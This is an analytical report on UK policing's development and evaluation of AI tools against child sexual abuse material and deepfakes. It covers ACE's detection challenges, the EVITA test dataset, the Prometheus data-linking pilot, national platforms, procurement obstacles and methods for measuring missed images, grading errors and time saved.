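Teams had eight weeks and a purpose-built platform with about two million real and synthetic files for training and testing. They submitted 17 entries, and in July 2024 six teams presented their work to more than 200 people at the Ministry of Sound, a London nightclub. The six presenting teams were Frazer-Nash, IBM, Oxford Wave Research, Open Origins, the University of Southampton and Naimuri. All but IBM and Open Origins then went on to benchmark testing and user trials.

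Frazer-Nash's entry paired an image classifier with a method that compares a video's content with outside sources, according to the company's *Taking on the Deepfake challenge in security and policing* (2025). This comparison makes sense for a faked speech by a politician, but it would probably help much less with abuse filmed in a private bedroom, where there may be no outside account to compare.

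No accuracy figures are public for any of the four. In December 2025, Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge* still described them as in benchmark testing and user trials, but its wording was so close to ACE's own account from early that year that this may not have been new information. Independent scores would be especially useful because Naimuri presented jointly with QinetiQ, then ACE's private partner. ACE concluded that carefully chosen files had been critical to progress, and that files closer to real police work would have helped.

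### EVITA and the "gold standard" dataset

ACE applied that lesson to EVITA ("evaluating video, text and audio"), a government tool for detecting AI-generated content. It did the work for Dstl, the government's defence science laboratory, and the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser, which wanted advice on developing the tool further. ACE put less emphasis on the volume of data and built what it calls a reusable "gold standard" dataset for testing detectors, including those aimed at child sexual abuse material. It has not published the dataset's size.

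A smaller test set can be better than two million files because adding files reduces only random sampling error. With 2,000 real photographs, a tester can measure a false positive rate of 2 per cent to within about 0.6 percentage points either way, which is close enough for most decisions. Millions more would narrow that margin, but if they were well-lit studio portraits, the result would still be a poor guide to how a tool performs on dim, blurred phone pictures. The set needs enough of every kind of image that police encounter, with labels that are certainly correct.

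The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) says it drew on insights from Naimuri and Bays Consulting, but doesn't say what each contributed. The commission ended with recommendations for EVITA and a repeatable test procedure. Naimuri also entered the challenge, so ACE was taking advice on testing from a company that builds detectors.

Dstl staff presented what was probably related work to an advisory group of academics in January 2025. Science & Technology in Policing's *Insights from the Generative AI Academic Advisory Group* (2025) records that the staff had tested Dstl's own detectors on AI-generated abuse images and fake audio. They measured overall performance, how much computing power the detectors needed, and whether the detectors treated demographic groups differently. If a detector mislabelled real photographs of children from one ethnic group as AI-generated more often, police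 could overlook those children more often. The published note has no scores, and ACE gives none for EVITA either.

### Where a detector fits in an investigation

Another ACE commission studied how investigators work before choosing any software. ACE worked with the suppliers Blueprint, CameraForensics and TRMG to identify the stage of a case where a detector would be most useful. It found that the greatest difficulty was in digital forensics, where officers extract and sort the contents of seized devices.

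The national policing lead on child sexual abuse material reported much the same to the advisory group in January 2025, probably from the same project. Officers have to prioritise and grade images before they can start identifying victims, so a detector would have to work early, on all the files. If officers use it to remove images, a wrong flag does the most harm at this stage, because nobody may look at the picture again. Later, an investigator studying one child has time to weigh the detector's score against the other evidence in the case.

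ACE next intended to run a proof of concept or trial an existing product, but it has not announced a result. A national pilot that Greater Manchester Police helped to set up may be connected, although Rackham does not mention ACE or name the tools. In the pilot, police tested several detectors still in development on finished cases to see whether they could distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. This is a good design because investigators may already know where many of the images came from. The results were reported as "mixed", without figures.

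### The taxonomy and the reports on criminal use

Testers also need shared definitions, because if one company counts a retouched photograph as synthetic and another does not, their accuracy figures measure different things. ACE therefore wrote a taxonomy of deepfakes and ways of detecting them, with a glossary of common terms. ACE says its staff reviewed more than 30 papers and consulted specialists. They classified types of deepfake, their uses and the points at which someone could intervene, but left out named products because these would soon be out of date. ACE meant the taxonomy to help government departments and other countries share information, but has not reported who has adopted it.

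ACE took the opposite approach for the Home Office's Public Safety Group and studied the products themselves. ACE's *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI* describes reports on image and video generators, chatbots, voice cloners and data analysis tools, covering the risks of each and the safeguards their makers had added. The reports were meant to show how criminals might use a product before cases began to arrive. A monthly newsletter on new products goes to more than 350 people in policing and law enforcement, but there is no public evidence yet of what readers have done differently because of it.

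### A second challenge and a common test

In January 2026 the government funded another Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Microsoft hosted. More than 350 people, including Interpol staff, took part over four days and had to tell real, fake and partly altered media apart under time pressure. Victim identification was one of the scenarios, according to the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*.

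The Home Office, ACE and their partners also launched a framework for testing detectors against the same real-world problems. The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* said in February 2026 that the results would set new standards for industry "once complete". The government does not appear to have published any results as of late 2026. A common test would let police compare products on equal terms for the first time, but they would need a separate score for abuse images, because a detector that does well on faked celebrity videos could do badly on abuse images.

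## Prometheus and the move from trials to everyday police use

Once ACE has handed over a prototype, someone else has to pay for the tool, connect it to police systems and support it for years. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that researchers counted 70 AI tools in policing, of which 27 were in live use and about 34 were still in a pilot or trial. When ACE drew up options for a national police AI lab, it also found that most experiments remained "limited to niche capabilities or individual forces", according to its *Developing an AI lab for UK policing*.

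### What Prometheus does

Prometheus, which police are piloting on child sexual abuse cases, is partway through the move from trials to everyday use. It speeds up the examination of data from seized devices and helps investigators connect information held in different systems. The Accelerated Capability Environment's *ACE delivers Prometheus as a scalable capability for policing* (September 2025) says investigators waste effort seeking data that already exists elsewhere. For example, a suspect's phone might contain a username that another force recorded months earlier, when a child reported being groomed. A detective who has to search each system separately may never connect the two, but software that compares data across systems could find the match and lead the detective to another victim.

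ACE does not describe Prometheus as an image classifier or mention it grading pictures or recognising AI-generated ones. A linking tool also makes different mistakes from a classifier. A false link could draw someone into an abuse investigation because they once had the suspect's phone number. A missed link may do more harm than having no tool if the detective stops looking because the tool found nothing.

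The project is led by the National Data and Analytics Office (NDAO), which is trying to centralise how forces use data and buy analysis tools. The project manager, Rachel Wilson, is a detective superintendent in the Police Service of Northern Ireland. ACE helped the NDAO develop Prometheus and launch it on a national platform, but has not named the suppliers or explained how the software finds links. ACE calls Prometheus a "vehicle" for a range of data technologies rather than a single product. That makes it easier to adapt but harder to evaluate, because a result from one force may not apply to another that uses different components.

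In September 2025 five forces were using Prometheus in a live pilot, and the long-term aim was to use it for many other crimes. Ten months later, Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) still put the number at five, without naming the forces, and described national roll-out as the aim. ACE says it measures success by "speed, efficiency, and mission impact", but neither it nor the NDAO appears to have published a figure for any of these. The pilot shows that officers can run Prometheus on real cases, but not yet that it speeds up those cases or helps police protect more children.

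### Why it runs on a national platform

Prometheus runs on the National Policing Capabilities Environment (NPCE), a secure cloud platform. The Police Digital Service, a company that provides national police technology, launched the platform in 2025. Microsoft's *Transforming policing with AI* says it runs on Azure and lets forces share applications. Without it, each of the 43 forces in England and Wales might have to install, security-check and maintain its own copy of a tool. The Police Digital Service finished delivering the platform in May 2026, according to Police Oracle's *PDS finishes delivery of national cloud service* (2026).

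An earlier ACE tool took about four years to get from the first request to a trial on a national platform. In 2020 ACE was asked to help with "county lines", the drug trade in which city gangs often use children to sell in smaller towns. It developed software that finds patterns in location data and tested it in a small trial. By 2024 this was the first tool on trial on the Police Digital Service's new national platform, probably the future NPCE, according to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Annual Review 2023–24* (2024).

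Expansion can be much faster once a shared platform exists. The Tackling Organised Exploitation programme (TOEX) has a platform that gives police translation, transcription and data analysis tools. In August 2025, 13 forces had access, and the government provided £426,000 to add the rest, according to the UK government's *Police to get cutting edge technology to tackle grooming gangs*. All 43 had access by April 2026. However, a tool like Prometheus also needs data from each force's own systems. The Metropolitan Police alone has 2,200 datasets in more than 600 systems, Computer Weekly reports.

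### Obstacles after the trial

The Police Foundation's *The Power of Information* lists procurement, budgets, fragmentation and a weak centre among the barriers to better police technology. It also lists the "valley of death", a common name for the gap between a promising trial and a funded service.

ACE's competitions let a police customer try a small company's product quickly, but they do not determine who will buy it over the next five years. Larger purchases face stricter checks, sometimes for good reason. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million Metropolitan Police contract with the data company Palantir because the proposal had not shown value for money. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, then warned that procurement policy could stop police from using new technology effectively.

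Prometheus also has competitors. According to documents obtained by Computer Weekly, police chiefs worried that using it alongside Palantir's Nectar, a BAE Systems product and existing police databases risked "excessive costs" and "architectural incoherence", because all of them would draw on the same data. The NDAO's answer is a national data service that will give officers access to data from outside their own force. Jacques (2026) reports in *Bridging the gap between force data to ‘better join the dots’* that analytical tools will be able to plug into the service once they have been shown to be safe, reliable and compliant, so Prometheus may have to be tested again before it gets a permanent place.

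The ownership of Prometheus is also unsettled. The NDAO leads the project, while the Police Digital Service hosts the platform and depends on public money, including a £32 million Home Office grant in 2023-24, as Computer Weekly reported. The government now plans to absorb the Police Digital Service into a new national policing body. *Police.AI*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, says the Home Office wants one body to handle police procurement and technology policy. This could fix much of the fragmentation, but Prometheus could also have to change hosts just as it is ready to expand.

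PoliceAI, another national body, launched in June 2026. It has £75 million over three years and plans to pilot tools that sort and summarise digital evidence in up to ten forces, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). Its projects include technology to identify and categorise child sexual abuse images, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*. The Home Office announced a classifier for that job seven years earlier. PoliceAI may improve on that classifier or replace it, but the new project suggests that police do not consider the problem solved.

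Tools that produce evidence must also meet forensic standards. A forensic unit in England and Wales must validate its methods by testing that they work reliably for their intended purpose, and many kinds of digital work also require accreditation by an outside body. A significant software update can mean more testing. A tool that only suggests leads may face fewer of these demands, but Computer Weekly notes that intelligence-only outputs are generally not admissible in court. If Prometheus linked two suspects, an investigator might still have to establish the connection from the original phone records before a prosecutor could use it.

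### The 2021 forensic commissions

ACE had already looked for ways to make validation easier. In 2021 the Forensic Capability Network (FCN), which supports police forensic units, ran five commissions through ACE in 12 weeks. They covered automating validation, automating child sexual exploitation casework, digital ethics, text analysis and privacy.

For the text analysis commission, six companies demonstrated software that groups large numbers of messages and assesses their tone, which could help police find possible grooming. The privacy work followed concerns from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, that police were taking too much data from people's phones. Suppliers showed how an officer could set keywords or dates before extracting anything from a victim's phone, instead of copying everything and filtering it afterwards.

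These commissions came before the proof-of-concept stage. Simon Cullen, the network's lead digital scientist, said the aim was to learn whether the ideas were viable and "how far off we are from developing a proof of concept". The network planned to try some of them on live data, but there appears to be no public account of whether it did.

Police did pursue the privacy idea elsewhere. Science & Technology in Policing's *Project Odyssey* describes a later proof of concept for more selective extraction, which Gloucestershire Police used in active cases. It reports much shorter waits for victims' and witnesses' devices, but also raises the question of whether the approach would hold up in court. The article shows that the 2021 idea was practical, but it does not connect the project to ACE or show that the commission led to the project.

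The network was also involved in CSE Automate, a separate project to automate work on child sexual exploitation cases. It ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and involved 20 forces. It left forces a calculator for estimating the benefits and more than 60 documents, including workflows and configuration guides. *Automation and AI within CSE* (Smith, 2022) reported that Greater Manchester Police, which hosted one of the pilots, planned to automate the identification of indecent images from January 2023. Each of the other forces still had to find the money and staff to use the documents.

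### What a time saving means

A tool can be ten times faster at one task and still make only a modest difference to a case. Suppose a case takes 100 hours of work, 20 of them spent grading images. A tenfold speed-up cuts grading to two hours, which saves 18 hours and leaves 82. The whole case is 18 per cent shorter. More generally, if a task takes up a fraction *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the fraction of the total saved is

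*p*(1 − 1/*s*)

Even instant grading would save only 20 hours here, because the other 80 hours would not change. Police can therefore infer little about the length of an investigation from the Home Office's 2019 claim of a tenfold gain in grading speed unless they also know what share of the investigation is grading.

An 18 per cent saving can still matter a great deal to a unit with a backlog. If the unit receives 11 such cases a month but can finish only ten, its queue grows by 12 cases a year. With 18 per cent less work per case, the same staff could finish about 12 a month and the queue would start to shrink, provided managers use the time saved for other cases.

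The reported savings from CSE Automate were much larger. According to FCN, the Greater Manchester pilot saved an average of 9.5 hours per case, an improvement of 55 per cent. If that means cases took 55 per cent less time, the average fell from about 17 hours to eight. If it means officers worked 55 per cent faster, the average fell from about 27 hours to 17. Even 27 hours seems short for a full investigation, so "case" probably means the processing of devices and images. The figures come from early user testing, which makes them more useful than a supplier's estimate, but FCN did not publish the number of cases or describe how it chose them.

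A government press statement in August 2025 said officers had used the TOEX tools 12,500 times, saving more than £20 million and 16,000 investigator hours. The time saved averages about 77 minutes per use, which is plausible for translation or transcription. But the money saved works out at £1,250 per hour saved, far more than an investigator costs, so most of it must have come from something other than investigators' time.

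The TOEX Programme's *2025–26 End of Year Report* (2026) helps explain the gap. By 20 April 2026 the programme had counted 48,990 uses and 5,780 registered users, and it put "savings opportunities" at £61.09 million. It calculates savings from the number of characters translated and minutes transcribed, so the total is probably close to what forces would have paid for the same work elsewhere. A force that would never have paid to translate an entire phone gains a translation but does not save that money. The user count is good evidence that officers have tried the tools, but not of how much the tools helped.

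The TOEX Programme also makes a more informative comparison, between operations it supports and similar ones it does not. Since the programme began, supported operations have taken an average of 233 days to achieve a substantial fall in a threat's risk score, compared with 283 days for the others. In 2025-26 they were slightly slower (133 days against 122), but their average fall in risk was almost 80 per cent larger. TOEX may receive harder cases, and it supplies analysts as well as software, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the tools.

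### What a sound evaluation would measure

An evaluation of an image tool should start with the abuse images it misses. Officers could check a random sample of the files that the tool marked as harmless, without knowing how it had classified them. If they checked 3,000 and found no abuse, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the files marked as harmless showed abuse. If the tool had removed 100,000 files, that could still leave as many as 100 abuse images among them. Testing the tool on closed cases that officers have already graded in full would give a more precise answer.

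Evaluators should count each kind of grading error separately. If 90 per cent of the illegal images in a test are Category C, a tool that labels everything Category C will be 90 per cent accurate but misgrade every Category A image. Trained officers also disagree about some images, so evaluators should compare how often the tool errs with how often officers disagree with each other.

For Prometheus, evaluators would instead check how many of its suggested links were correct and how many known links it missed.

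Time to safeguarding should be measured from the first report or the seizure of a device until someone acts to protect the child. If a device spends months in a queue, faster processing can leave this time almost unchanged. The Police Ombudsman's *PSNI did not have capacity or capability to manage risk* describes such a problem in Northern Ireland, where the police cybercrime centre prioritised terrorism and serious crime. This disproportionately delayed the examination of devices from the team that protects children online. Faster software would have shortened the queue, but the team's devices would still have waited behind others.

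The number of children identified is the measure closest to what police want to achieve, but it is hard to measure in a small pilot. If five forces would normally identify 40 children in a year, chance alone could move the total between about 28 and 52, so a rise to 48 would not show that the tool had caused it. Evaluators would need to combine results from many forces or follow them for several years.

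Evaluators also need to measure officer welfare separately. CSE Automate reported "improved wellbeing through reduced human exposure" to abuse images, but less exposure does not guarantee better health. If software removes harmless pictures, an officer may spend fewer hours viewing images but see severe abuse much more often during those hours. Evaluators could record how many abuse images each officer views, and compare psychological screening results and sick leave before and after the tool is introduced.

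Forces would also need a fair comparison group. They rarely all receive a new tool at once, so the NDAO could choose the order at random and compare forces that had Prometheus with those still waiting. This could ease concerns about withholding a promising tool from child abuse cases for the sake of a trial. College of Policing guidance recommends supplementing randomised trials of complex tools with interviews and surveys that help explain the results.

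The evaluator's independence also matters. Computer Weekly reported that Accenture is partly auditing Bedfordshire Police's pilot of Palantir Nectar, although it has a global partnership with Palantir and could gain from further government contracts. Bedfordshire Police is also running an internal evaluation, but the force has its own stake in the pilot's success.

The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) describes most forces' own assessments as positive but calls for "more robust impact evaluation". The college and the consultancy Crest Advisory planned to compare the tools' costs and uses by April 2026 and design options for later studies of their effects, but the college does not appear to have published the results. PoliceAI already plans to extend its digital evidence tools to every force in 2027, which would leave evaluators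 with no forces without the tools for comparison.
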